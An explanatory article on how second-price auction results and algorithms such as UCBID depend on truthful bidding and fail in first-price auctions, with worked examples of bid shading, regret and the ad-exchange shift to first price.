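# Why results for second-price auctions fail in first-price auctions, and how to bid when bidding your value earns nothing

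## The two payment rules and what truthful bidding means

In first-price and second-price sealed-bid auctions for a single item, each bidder privately submits one bid to the seller, and the highest bid wins. The formats differ only in what the winner pays, which is her own bid in a first-price auction and the highest bid anyone else made in a second-price auction. Economists also call the second format a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, who showed in 1961 that a bidder in it can do no better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to her.

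That advice fails in a first-price auction, where bidding your value can never make a profit. Buyers there bid below their value, which economists call bid shading. The practice began offline, and *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020) cites evidence of it from sales of American radio spectrum, oil deposits, cattle and Treasury debt. Until about 2017, most exchanges for online display advertising ran second-price auctions, and researchers developed many theorems and bidding algorithms for that rule. Most of the large exchanges have since moved to first price, so bid shading now matters on a larger scale. Anyone who wants to reuse the older work has to know where it assumes that bidders bid their values.

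### The payoffs

Write v for the bidder's value, meaning the most the item is worth to her in money, and b for her bid. Write m for the competing bid, the highest bid made by anyone else in the same auction. From her side m sums up the whole competition: two rivals or two hundred, only the best of their bids can beat her or set her price. She wins when b is at least m. Giving her the ties is a convention, which Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2023) adopt in *The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations*, and it saves a good deal of fuss. Her payoff is then:

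- at second price, v − m if b ≥ m, and 0 otherwise;
- at first price, v − b if b ≥ m, and 0 otherwise.

The two lines differ by one letter. In a second-price auction, her bid appears only in the condition for winning, so it determines whether she gets the item but not what she pays. In a first-price auction, her bid determines both, so bidding higher means she wins more often but earns less each time she wins.

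Suppose the item is worth 10 to the bidder. The table shows her payoff from bids of 7, 10 and 12 against three possible competing bids.

| Competing bid | Second price: bid 7 | bid 10 | bid 12 | First price: bid 7 | bid 10 | bid 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In the second-price half, the entry under 10 is at least as good as any other in its row. In the first-price half, every entry under 10 is zero.

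### Why bidding the value is safe at second price

The three rows don't prove the general result, but the proof is short. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) gives it by cases, comparing a bid of v with some other bid b while the competing bid m is held fixed at any level.

The first case is a bid b above the value v. If m is at most v, bids of b and v both win and pay m. If m is above b, both lose. The results differ only when m is above v and no higher than b. Then b wins an item worth v at a price of m, a loss of m − v, while a bid of v would have lost the auction and cost nothing.

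Now suppose the bid is below the value, b < v. Again, this bid and a bid of v both win at the same price if m ≤ b, and both lose if m > v. The results differ only when b < m ≤ v. The lower bid then loses an auction that a bid of v would have won, and so gives up a profit of v − m, which is zero if m = v.

Bidding above or below v never helps, and each hurts against some competing bids. Game theorists therefore call bidding v a weakly dominant strategy. The dominance is weak because other bids often do just as well, as 7 and 12 both do against a competing bid of 4.

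The argument does not depend on how likely any value of m is. The rivals may be shrewd or foolish, and their values may follow any distribution or none. The bidder doesn't need to forecast them and can put all her effort into estimating what the item is worth to her. A second-price bidding program therefore needs little more than a good estimate of v.

This result assumes that the bidder knows v when she bids, that she wants the largest possible difference between value and payment, and that her bid affects nothing outside this auction. The last assumption fails when she has a budget or when sellers study past bids before setting later prices.

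The theorem shows that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, but it doesn't follow that everyone will bid their value, which some proofs require. Nedelec and colleagues point out that the truthful outcome need not be the only equilibrium. Suppose Ann values an item at 10 and Bob values it at 6, yet Bob bids 20 and Ann bids 0. Bob wins and pays nothing, even though Ann values the item more. Ann could outbid him only by paying 20, so she has no reason to change her bid, and Bob cannot improve on a price of zero. Bob's bid is reckless, because he would pay more than the item is worth to him if Ann bid between 6 and 20. Nedelec and colleagues, like most of the literature, set such cases aside as pathological.

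### Why the same bid earns nothing at first price

If a bidder bids her value in a first-price auction (b = v), she gets v − v = 0 if she wins and zero if she loses. Her payoff is therefore zero for every m, whatever we assume about the competition.

In a paper on first-price auctions, the statement that a bidder "cannot bid her true value" means that she cannot profit from that bid, although the rules allow it.

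In a first-price auction, any bid below v is at least as good as bidding v, because it never loses money and makes a profit whenever it wins. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* gives an example in which an item is worth $10.00 to the bidder and the next-best bid is $1.00. A bidder who knew this could bid $1.01 and make a profit of $8.99, whereas if she bid her value she would pay $10.00 and make nothing.

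But she does not know the next-best bid, m. If it had been $9.00, a bid of $1.01 would have lost her a sale on which she could have made almost a dollar. In a first-price auction, the ideal bid is m if m is below v, so it changes with m. Vickrey's result therefore has no first-price counterpart, because no single bid is best whatever the others do. She has to weigh the margin v − b against the win probability F(b), the chance that a bid of b is at least as high as the competing bid. How far below v she should bid depends on the shape of F.

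Nedelec and colleagues show that a bidder with any chance of winning at a price up to her value does better by bidding below it, even when all her rivals bid theirs. Suppose her value is v and a bid of b wins with probability F(b). If F is continuous and starts from zero, some bid b below v wins with probability F(v)/2. That bid earns her (v − b) × F(v)/2 on average, which is more than the zero she would earn by bidding v. The exception is a bidder with no chance of winning at any price up to v. Every bid up to v earns her nothing, so she can do no better than bid v.

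### A truthful mechanism is a kind of rule

Truthful bidding means bidding your value, b = v. An auction is called truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if truthful bidding is a best choice for every bidder whatever the others bid. A weaker property, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that truthful bidding by everyone be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, meaning that each bidder's rule is a best reply to the others' rules given what that bidder believes about the others' values. The second-price auction has the stronger property and therefore the weaker one. The first-price auction in general has neither, by the argument just given.

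Truthful bidding has little to do with honest character. Even a dishonest person will bid her value in a second-price auction, because no other bid earns her more. Shading in a first-price auction isn't lying, since a bid is an offer to buy at a price and doesn't claim that the price is the most the bidder would give. In a second-price paper, the truthfulness in "assume bidders are truthful" is usually a consequence of the payment rule, and it no longer follows when the rule changes. Readers may mistake it for an assumption about good behaviour, which might hold in any auction with the right participants, partly because economists speak of bidders "reporting" or "revealing" their values, as if shading were a false report.

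### Repeated auctions and regret

An advertiser's software enters a very long series of auctions. F is unknown at the start, but the software can learn about it along the way. Let vₜ, bₜ and mₜ be the value, bid and competing bid in auction t, where t runs from 1 to T. Total profit alone is a poor measure of how well the software did, since a low total may only mean that competition was strong.

Researchers use regret instead: the gap between what the bidder earned over the T auctions and what the best rule in some stated comparison class would have earned in the same auctions. With single fixed bids as the class, and uₜ(b) standing for the first-price payoff of bid b in auction t,

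regret = (largest value over b of Σ uₜ(b)) − Σ uₜ(bₜ),

where both sums run over all T auctions. If values, competing bids or the bidder's own choices are random, each sum becomes an expectation.

Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder in each of three first-price auctions, and the competing bids are 4, 6 and 9. A fixed bid of 4 wins once and earns 6, a fixed bid of 6 wins twice and earns 8, and a fixed bid of 9 wins all three and earns 3. The best fixed bid is 6, with a total of 8. A bidder who bids 10, then 7, then 5 earns 0, 3 and 0, so her regret is 5. If she bids her value every time, she earns nothing and her regret is 8, and it grows by another 8 each time the three auctions are repeated. Under the second-price rule, truthful bids in these auctions earn 6, 4 and 1, and no other bids could earn more.

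The goal of a learning algorithm for first-price auctions is regret that grows more slowly than the number of auctions, T, so that the average regret per auction shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like the square root of T, quadrupling the number of auctions only doubles the regret, so the average halves.

Low regret means little if the bidder is compared only with weak strategies. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compare her with the best fixed bid, which is reasonable in their setting because she doesn't know what an advertising slot is worth until she has bought it, so she can't adjust her bid to its value. If she does know her value beforehand and it varies from 2 to 10, a fixed bid is a poor standard. Han, Weissman and colleagues instead use rules that turn each value into a bid, in their slides *Learning to Bid in Repeated First-price Auctions*. When the competing bids are independent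 draws from one unchanging distribution, they allow every such rule. When an adversary may choose the competing bids, they allow only rules under which a one-dollar change in value moves the bid by at most one dollar.

### What the bidder sees afterwards

How fast she can learn depends on what the seller discloses after each auction. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues distinguish four cases, given below under plainer names that describe what the bidder is told. They call the third "semi-transparent" feedback and the fourth "bandit" feedback.

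| Feedback | After a win she knows | After a loss she knows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | her value and m | her value and m | A dealer bids for silver; the seller publishes all bids, and the day's market price appears that evening |
| Transparent | her value and m | m | An advertiser always learns the price needed to win, but sees whether the user clicked only if her ad ran |
| Winning-bid | her value, and that m was no higher than her bid | m | An estate lets a field by sealed bids and announces only the highest |
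| Win/loss | her value, and that m was no higher than her bid | that m was higher than her bid | An exchange returns "won" or "lost" |

The bidder can work out what she earned under all four kinds of feedback, but they differ in how much she learns about what other bids would have earned. If she knows her value before bidding, full and transparent feedback are equivalent, and the kinds of feedback differ only in what she learns about m.

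The payment rule also affects what bidders learn about each other's bids. In a second-price auction, the winner learns the highest competing bid because that is the price she pays, while the losers may not see any bid but their own. In a first-price auction that publishes only the winning bid, the losers see the bid that beat them, but the winner can't tell how much less she could have bid and still won.

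### Why the advertising exchanges changed

When someone opens a publisher's web page with space for an advertisement, the page sends a request to an ad exchange, which runs an auction for that single showing, or impression. Advertisers usually hire firms called demand-side platforms, whose software bids for them. The whole process takes milliseconds. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) puts the volume on one exchange at hundreds of billions of auctions a day.

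The second-price rule worked acceptably until publishers began putting each impression through several auctions at once instead of one. Under the older "waterfall" arrangement, a publisher offered a slot to one source of demand after another in a set order. Header bidding, which *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) dates to around 2014–2015, let all of them compete for the slot at the same time, and the publisher took the best offer.

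*Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions* (Han, Zhou and Weissman, 2020) gives an example in which the highest bidder loses because separate exchanges each run a second-price auction for the same slot. One exchange receives bids of 3 and 5, and another receives bids of 10 and 1. The winner's price is therefore 3 on the first exchange and 1 on the second. The exchanges send these prices to the publisher, which picks the higher one and gives the slot to the bidder who offered 5, even though another bidder was willing to pay 10.

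A higher bid would not have saved her. Had she offered 100, her exchange would still have sent forward a price of 1, because her only rival there had bid 1. Nor is second pricing at fault by itself: one second-price auction among all four bidders would have given her the slot at a price of 5, which is better for the publisher as well. The damage comes from running two of them side by side and then comparing their prices. If each exchange charges first price, it sends forward its highest bid, 5 from one and 10 from the other, and the highest bid overall always wins. (The highest bid, that is. Once bidders shade, it may not come from the bidder with the highest value.)

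Google's system had this structure. *An update on first price auctions for Google Ad Manager* (Bigler, 2019) describes a second-price auction among one group of buyers. The winning price then went into a first-price comparison with the publisher's other campaigns and bids from other exchanges. A buyer could win the first stage with a high bid and enter the second with a low price.

Goke and colleagues trace the shift to a motive besides header bidding. Publishers saw large gaps between the top two bids, sometimes as much as 70%, and wanted some of that money. They raised their price floors to get it, and advertisers came to suspect that sellers were setting the floors after seeing the bids. In a first-price auction, a bidder at least knows beforehand what she will pay if she wins. *Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?* (2020) offers a more theoretical explanation.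 In its model of competing exchanges, whenever some are not running first-price auctions, at least one of those can gain market share by switching, so the only equilibrium has all of them running first-price auctions. That would explain why the industry moved more or less together, and it is compatible with the other explanations.

The usual summary, "2017 to 2021", simplifies the dates a little. OpenX (2017) launched first-price auctions alongside its second-price ones on 7 September 2017, and its co-founder Jason Fairchild gave "today's header bidding world" as the reason. Rubicon Project (2018) told investors in March 2018 that it had made first price the default in header-bidding transactions. According to *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026), AppNexus and Index Exchange also began in 2017 and had finished by 2018.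 AppNexus probably hadn't finished by then, because the publishers that Goke and colleagues followed on that exchange switched in batches, the first in September 2017 and the last in June 2020.

Google's move is the best documented. Cox (2019) announced it in *Simplifying programmatic* on 6 March 2019, for display and video space sold through Google Ad Manager, the company's system for publishers. In September, Bigler (2019) said in *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners* that the full roll-out would start the following week, and promised buyers the "minimum bid price to win" after each auction, which is transparent feedback in the sense of the table above. Google (2019) gave 25 September as the day its Ad Exchange traffic changed over, with up to 3% staying at second price for monitoring. In the same notice, it urged buyers who still relied on its Bid Translation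 Service to learn to bid at first price themselves, since the service would end in early 2020. In release notes of 16 December, Google (2019) instead dated the changeover to October and confirmed that all the traffic was now at first price. AdSense, Google's service for placing ads on other people's sites, changed last. Google (2021) announced that change on 7 October 2021 and completed it on 17 November.

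Second-price auctions remained in use. Cox stated that the 2019 change did not affect auctions for ads on Google Search and YouTube, and the AdSense change excluded AdSense for Search and AdSense for Shopping. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes that some display exchanges still offered second-price auctions after the large ones had switched. A firm that buys advertising widely may therefore need a bidding program for each format, and has to know which format an auction uses before it bids.

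## Checking whether a second-price result depends on truthful bidding

Proofs about second-price auctions often rely on truthful bidding without listing it as an assumption, because it follows from the payment rule. To reuse such a result for first-price auctions, a reader has to find where the proof relies on truthful bidding. One way is to go through the proof line by line, replace the second-price payoff with the first-price payoff, and check which lines still hold. The bound for UCBID, a bidding algorithm from *Online learning in repeated auctions* (Weed, Perchet and Rigollet, 2015), is convenient to practise on because its proof is short and uses the second-price rule at several separate points.

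### The UCBID algorithm

Weed and colleagues study a bidder who learns what an item is worth only after buying it. The values lie between 0 and 1 and vary randomly around a fixed mean, v. If the bidder knew v, bidding v every time would be optimal, so she only has to learn that one number.

The difficulty is that she gets data only from the auctions she wins. If the first few items disappoint her, she may lower her bid, stop winning, and never find out that she was unlucky. UCBID guards against this by bidding more than the current estimate. In the first auction the bidder bids 1, which makes sure she wins. After t auctions, of which she has won w, she bids

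b = v̂ + √(3 log t / 2w),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here v̂ is the average of the values she has seen, and log is the natural logarithm. The square root is a confidence margin, which shrinks as she wins more often. With v̂ = 0.6, a bidder who has won 50 of 100 auctions adds a margin of 0.37 and bids 0.97. Once she has won 6,000 of 10,000, the margin is down to 0.05 and she bids 0.65.

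Weed and colleagues prove that the expected regret over T auctions, measured against the best fixed bid, is at most

3 + min(12 log T / Δ, 2√(6T log T)),

where Δ is the width of the gap just above v that contains no competing bids. If competing bids come arbitrarily close to v from above, the gap closes and only the square-root term matters. Over a million auctions that term is about 18,200, or less than 0.02 per auction. A gap of 0.1 brings the bound down to about 1,700. The competing bids may follow any pattern, even a malicious one, provided that each is independent of the value of the item on sale.

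### The proof at second price

The value of the item in auction t is independent of both the competing bid mₜ and the bidder's own bid bₜ. The proof therefore starts by replacing the value with its mean, v, in expected payoffs. A win in auction t is then worth v − mₜ on average.

The next step is to find the best fixed bid. A win is profitable on average exactly when mₜ is below v, and bidding v wins all of those auctions and no unprofitable ones. This is true in each auction separately, so v is the best fixed bid for any sequence of competing bids. Weed and colleagues can therefore write down what the benchmark earns without knowing anything about the rivals.

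They then compare bₜ with v. The payoffs differ only when mₜ lies between the two bids, as in the general argument for truthful bidding. In that case, bidding too low misses a profit of v − mₜ, which is at most 1, and bidding too high loses mₜ − v, which is less than bₜ − v.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how likely an average is to stray far from its mean, the chance that UCBID bids below v in auction t is at most 1/t². These chances add up to less than 1.65 over any number of auctions, so missed profits add little to the total loss.

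Overbids are frequent because the margin is meant to produce them. An overbid costs the bidder something only if it wins, and every win gives her another observation, which shrinks the margin. After n wins, her bid is above v by at most about twice the margin, or √(6 log T / n). Summing this from n = 1 to T gives at most 2√(6T log T), the main term of the bound. If there is a gap Δ, overbids become harmless once they are less than Δ above v. That happens after about 6 log T / Δ² wins, so the sum is at most about 12 log T / Δ.

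Although the proof depends on the competing bid, m, UCBID's formula does not include it. Weed and colleagues consider this an advantage on ad exchanges, where a platform might prefer to withhold prices until the end of the day.

They also prove a faster rate when competing bids are drawn independently from one distribution that isn't too concentrated just above v. In the most natural case, regret then grows only like the square of log T. A small bidding mistake costs very little in this setting. If m is uniform on [0, 1], a bid that misses v by 0.1 changes the result with probability 0.1 and loses 0.05 on average when it does, for an expected cost of 0.005.

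Anyone who uses this faster rate should take it from *Efficient Algorithms for Stochastic Repeated Second-price Auctions* (Achddou, Cappé and Garivier, 2020), which corrects a gap in the original argument. Because the bidder learns only from auctions she has won, the corrected bound is larger by a factor of 1/F(v), where F(v) is the chance of winning with a bid of v. The correction matters most for low-value items. With v = 0.01 and m uniform, the factor is 100, and the paper notes that click rates in online advertising are usually no more than a few per cent. Its general bound, of order √T log T, needs no assumption about F.

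### The same steps at first price

Now suppose that the winner pays her own bid.

| Step | What makes it work at second price | At first price |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each item's value by the mean v | The value is independent of the competing bid | Still holds |
| Take v as the best fixed bid | The winner pays m, so v wins exactly the profitable auctions | Fails: v earns nothing, and the best fixed bid depends on the competing bids |
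| Count a loss only when m lies between v and the bid | Two winning bids pay the same price | Fails: the higher of two winning bids always pays more |
| Show that bids below v are rare | Averages settle near their mean | Still holds, but bids above v now lose money on average whenever they win |
| Let the margin shrink with each win | More observations give a better estimate | Still holds, but the bids settle at v, where there is no profit |
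| Leave m out of the formula | The best bid is v whatever m is | Fails: the best bid changes with the distribution of m |

The statistical steps all still hold in a first-price auction. UCBID still learns the value v about as fast as before, but v is no longer the right bid.

If a bidder's value v is 0.6 and the highest competing bid m is uniform on [0, 1], a bid of b wins with probability b. The expected first-price payoff is (0.6 − b) × b, which is largest at b = 0.3. The bidder then wins three auctions in ten and makes 0.3 on each win, an average of 0.09 per auction. A bid of 0.6 wins twice as often but earns 0 because the bidder pays the full value.

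UCBID does slightly worse than that because it bids above 0.6 nearly always. By the ten-thousandth auction, the bidder has won roughly 7,000 times and is bidding about 0.645, so she loses around 0.03 per auction on average. This loss keeps shrinking as her bids approach 0.6, but she still misses the 0.09 per auction that the best fixed bid would earn. The expected number of auctions in which UCBID bids below 0.6 is less than two, so its regret over T auctions is at least 0.09 × (T − 2). After a million auctions, that is about 90,000, all that the best fixed bid would have earned. Under second-price rules, the same algorithm facing the same competition would have a regret of at most 18,200, against a benchmark that earns 180,000.

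Halving the bid would fix this example but fail in others. If m is 0.5 in every auction, for instance, the best bid is 0.5, which earns 0.1 each time, and a bid of 0.3 never wins. UCBID's bid approaches 0.6 in both cases because its formula does not distinguish a uniform m from a constant one.

According to *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity*, AppNexus reported in 2018 that many large buyers had apparently not yet adjusted their old bidding rules after exchanges switched to first-price auctions.

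### Three uses of truthful bidding

Truthful bidding does three different jobs in the second-price literature, and each needs a different repair.

A second-price result may rely on truthful bidding to choose the bid. UCBID estimates the value and bids the estimate plus a margin, while budget algorithms bid the value multiplied by a factor. In a first-price auction, the algorithm can keep the estimate but needs another calculation to turn it into a bid. Achddou, Cappé and Garivier (2021), in *Fast Rate Learning in Stochastic First Price Bidding*, adapt UCBID in this way. Their algorithm, UCBid1, adds a margin to the estimate v̂ and then chooses the bid b that maximises (v̂ + margin − b) × F(b). They prove that the best bid never falls when the value rises. An estimate that is slightly too high therefore still leads to a bid at least as high as the best one, and the bidder keeps winning often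 enough to learn.

UCBid1 can be used only when F is known. When F is unknown, a second version, UCBid1+, replaces F(b) with the share of past competing bids below b, so the bidder must see m after every auction. Achddou and colleagues remark that without F, the bidder would not know what to bid even if she knew v exactly.

Truthful bidding also supplies the benchmark for regret in second-price auctions, and carrying that benchmark over to first-price auctions can easily produce a theorem that is correct but useless. If we keep the rule "bid v every time", the benchmark earns zero, which a bidder who never entered an auction would match. If we instead keep the amount that rule earns in second-price auctions, the sum of v − m over all auctions with m below v, only a bidder who foresaw every competing bid could earn it. In the example with v = 0.6 and m uniform, the first benchmark is 0 per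 auction and the second is 0.18, while the best fixed bid earns 0.09.

Truthful bidding also lets a researcher or a seller read bids as values. Suppose that buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each buyer bids half her value. A seller who took the bids for values would conclude that nobody would pay more than 0.5, and that the best take-it-or-leave-it price for a single buyer is 0.25, when it is actually 0.5. Recovering values from shaded bids requires a theory of how buyers shade, and that theory may be wrong.

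UCBID uses truthful bidding to choose the bid and to set the benchmark, but it never infers values from bids, and the rivals can bid however they like. A seller's program that sets reserve prices from past bids may instead treat those bids as the bidders' values, without choosing any bids itself. If a paper assumes truthful bidding, the reader also needs to know what the assumption is used for.

### What still works

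The mean is still all the bidder needs to know about the item's value to her. Achddou and colleagues write her expected payoff from a bid of b as (v − b) × F(b), where v is her mean value and F(b) is the probability that b wins. She should therefore bid the same for an item worth 0.6 for certain as for an item worth 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise.

The second-price result that a bidder unsure of her value should bid its mean depends on the value and the competing bid being independent. Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.2, and her rivals know which. They bid 0.8 if it is worth 1 and 0.4 if it is worth 0.2. A bidder who doesn't know the value and bids the mean, 0.6, wins only when the item is worth 0.2. In a second-price auction she then pays 0.4 and loses 0.2, so she would do better to stay out.

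General bandit methods also carry over to first-price auctions. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the payoff of the one she chose. The simplest approach is to treat each bid on a grid, say every cent from zero to a dollar, as an option with an unknown average payoff. The learner observes what her bids earn under whatever payment rule applies, so she doesn't need a theorem about the best bid. But she learns slowly, because she sees the payoff of only one bid per auction.

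*Learning to Bid Without Knowing your Value* (Feng, Podimata and Syrgkanis, 2018) speeds this up with an algorithm called WIN-EXP. It covers second-price, first-price and all-pay auctions, where every bidder pays her bid even if she loses. The bidder gives each bid on the grid a weight and picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. With transparent feedback, she always sees m afterwards, and she sees her value if she wins. She uses this to estimate what every bid on the grid would have earned, then raises the weights of the bids that would have done well.

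To adapt WIN-EXP from second-price to first-price auctions, a bidder changes only the price in the payoff calculation, from the highest competing bid m to her own bid b. The regret bound is still of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. Feng and colleagues describe Weed and colleagues' earlier work as tailored to the second-price auction.

Even here the payment rule matters, but only for the spacing of the grid. In the earlier example, an item is worth 10 in each of three auctions, and the competing bids are 4, 6 and 9. At second price, every bid from 6 to just under 9 earns the same total of 10, so a grid that contains 7 but not 6 loses nothing. At first price, a bid of 6 earns 8 in total, a bid of 7 earns 6 and a bid of 8 earns 4, because the bidder pays one more unit per win each time she raises her bid by one. Feng and colleagues therefore need a finer grid at first price. For bids between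 0 and 1, they use a spacing of at most 1/T, which limits the total loss from rounding to 1 over the whole series.

The same flat stretches cause trouble in ExpTree, a second algorithm by Weed and colleagues, which has little to do with truthful bidding. They designed it for values and competing bids that follow no pattern, and they compare it with the best fixed bid in hindsight, which need not be an average value of any kind. ExpTree divides the range of bids at the competing bids seen so far, picks one of the resulting intervals, and bids at a random point inside it. At second price, every point in that interval would have earned the same payoff in those past auctions.

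In a first-price auction, the choice of bid within an interval matters a great deal. If the item is always worth 0.9 and the competing bid is always 0.5, a random bid between 0.5 and 1 averages 0.75 and earns 0.15 on average, while a bid of 0.5 would earn 0.4. More auctions don't help, because no competing bid falls inside the interval and divides it further.

### A checklist for other papers

A search for "truthful", "incentive compatible" and "dominant strategy" is a sensible start. Some authors are explicit about the matter. Castiglioni, Celli and Kroer (2024), in *Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity*, write that an earlier method for bidders with a budget and a required return relies crucially on second-price truthfulness. But the search can miss the dependence altogether. None of those words appears in the proof of UCBID's bound, where the second-price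 rule enters through an inequality about (v − m). These questions catch more:

1. **What does the algorithm output?** If it bids an estimated value, or a value times a factor, it needs a new last step that takes F into account.
2. **What would the benchmark earn at first price?** If the answer is zero, low regret means only that the bidder did not lose money. If the benchmark would have to foresee m, no algorithm may be able to come close.
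3. **Do the authors treat any two winning bids as equally good?** They may do so by counting losses only when m lies between two bids, or by choosing freely within an interval.
4. **Do they use bids as data about values?** If so, they need a model of shading before they can use first-price data.
5. **What does the bidder have to see?** An algorithm that works without m at second price will usually need some information about m at first price, and the exchange may not provide it.
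6. **What do they assume about the link between m and the bidder's own value or earlier bids?** A failure here can undo the result even at second price.

On the last question, *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026), a paper on datacentre networks, has a theorem about a bidder in repeated second-price auctions who takes part until she has won a set number of rounds. Bidding what a win in the current round adds to her utility is a weakly dominant strategy if she is a price-taker, meaning that her bid today does not change the prices she will face later. The theorem needs that condition even though every round is a second-price auction. A paper's result may therefore pass the first five questions and still fail in a market where rivals or sellers react to a bidder's bids.

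### Could a proxy shade on the bidder's behalf?

Economists usually answer such worries with the revelation principle. If an auction has an equilibrium, some truthful mechanism has the same outcome. The proof builds that mechanism by putting a proxy between each bidder and the auction. The bidder tells the proxy her value, and the proxy makes her equilibrium bid for that value. She has no reason to lie, because the proxy already makes the best bid for her true value. On this view, a first-price auction with good proxies is a truthful mechanism, and results about truthful bidders should apply to the values people report to their proxies.

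The construction is sound, but the proxy needs a rule for how far to shade bids. Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)*, point out that equilibrium bids depend on the distribution of the bidders' values, so the proxy's rule does too.

Suppose a firm builds a proxy for competing bids that are uniform on [0, 1]. The proxy bids half of whatever value it is given. A bidder with a value of 0.6 reports 0.6, the proxy bids 0.3, and she can do no better. Now let the competing bid be 0.5 in every auction. The proxy still bids 0.3 and never wins. If she reported a value of 1, it would bid 0.5, and she would win every time with a profit of 0.1. Lying is now profitable, though neither the proxy nor the auction rules have changed. To remove her reason to lie, the firm would have to give the proxy the right F, which the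 bidder lacked in the first place.

In a second-price auction, the seller sets the price after all the bids are in, so nobody has to forecast m. A proxy in a first-price auction does have to forecast it, because it must name its price beforehand.

*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) reviews mechanisms that must perform well without knowledge of the distribution, and states that the revelation principle does not hold for them. The loss from using only truthful mechanisms, which Hartline calls the revelation gap, can be small or complete. Feng and Hartline study bidders who all have the same known budget and whose values satisfy a regularity condition. In this setting, an all-pay auction gives the best possible total value without knowledge of the distribution, while every truthful mechanism without that knowledge can fall at least 1.3 per cent short.

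Hartline also gives a more extreme case, trade between one buyer and one seller. If a coin toss decides which of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they achieve at least half the gains of the best mechanism designed for the true distribution. No truthful mechanism designed without knowing the distribution can guarantee any fixed fraction of those gains. The coin toss works because the trader who makes the offer can use what she knows about the other.

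With enough data, a mediator such as an advertising platform can recommend bidding rules to all n bidders in a first-price auction so that no bidder could gain more than a small amount ε by departing from its recommendation. Fu and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions*, show that about n/ε² samples of the bidders' values are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For ten bidders with values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 100,000 samples.

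The samples have to be values rather than past bids, and Fu and Lin expect them to come from market research, surveys or simulation. They also assume bidders' values are independent of one another. A platform that bids for many advertisers might be able to collect such data, but a single bidder usually can't and has to learn about the competition from the auctions themselves.

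## Working out the best bid when the competition is known

Suppose the bidder has done that learning and knows F exactly. She still has to turn F and her value into a bid.

### Margin against the chance of winning

A bid of b earns (v − b) × F(b) on average, which is the margin times the chance of winning. Suppose the item is worth 12 to the bidder, and the competing bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 10.

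| Bid | Chance of winning | Margin | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/6 | 7 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 6 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 2/3 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 9 | 5/6 | 3 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

The best bid is 8. If the bidder raised it by 0.06, she would win one more auction in a hundred. Each extra win is worth about 4, so she would gain 0.04 per auction. But she would also pay 0.06 more in the two-thirds of auctions she already wins, which costs 0.04 per auction on average. The gain and the cost cancel, so she has no reason to change her bid.

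The same balance holds for any F with a density f, meaning the rate at which F rises with the bid. A small increase in the bid brings extra wins at rate f(b), each worth v − b, and raises the price of the F(b) wins she already had. At the best bid, f(b) × (v − b) = F(b), which rearranges to

b = v − F(b)/f(b).

This is the first-order condition, and it means she shades her bid by F(b)/f(b). Since b appears on both sides, a program usually has to solve the equation numerically. In the example, F(b)/f(b) is b − 4, so b = 12 − (b − 4) and b = 8.

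Whenever m is uniform between a low point L and a high point H, the best bid is halfway between L and v, unless that is above H. A bidder who values the item at 20 should bid 10 here, because 10 already wins every time. (Anyone who looks up this case in *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* should know that the paper prints the best bid with a minus sign, as half of v − L. The correct bid is half of v + L.)

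How much she shades her bid depends on the ratio of F to f, not on how often she wins. Suppose a very rich rival enters half of these auctions at random and outbids everyone. F(b) and f(b) both halve, so their ratio stays the same and the best bid is still 8. She now wins only a third of the time, but a higher bid would not win her any of the auctions the rich rival enters.

### When the best bid jumps

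The first-order condition identifies bids where the payoff has zero slope. There may be several, or none if F rises in steps. Suppose m is 0.2 or 0.5 with equal chance. A bid of 0.2 wins half the time and earns (v − 0.2)/2 on average, while a bid of 0.5 always wins and earns v − 0.5. Bids below 0.2 never win, and any other bid could be lowered to 0.2 or 0.5 without winning less often.

| Value | Bid 0.2 | Bid 0.35 | Bid 0.5 |
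|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.40 |

For values between 0.2 and 0.8, the best bid is 0.2. Above 0.8 it is 0.5, and at exactly 0.8 the two bids are equally good. A bidder whose value rises from 0.79 to 0.81 should therefore raise her bid from 0.2 to 0.5. Switching at slightly the wrong value costs her very little. For example, at a value of 0.79, bidding 0.5 instead of 0.2 costs her 0.005.

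Bidding an accurate forecast of m does worse than either of the other bids, as the middle column shows. The forecast here is 0.35, the average competing bid. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* reports a similar result from live advertising auctions, where maximising (v − b) × F(b) brought advertisers 7% more profit than bidding the most probable winning price.

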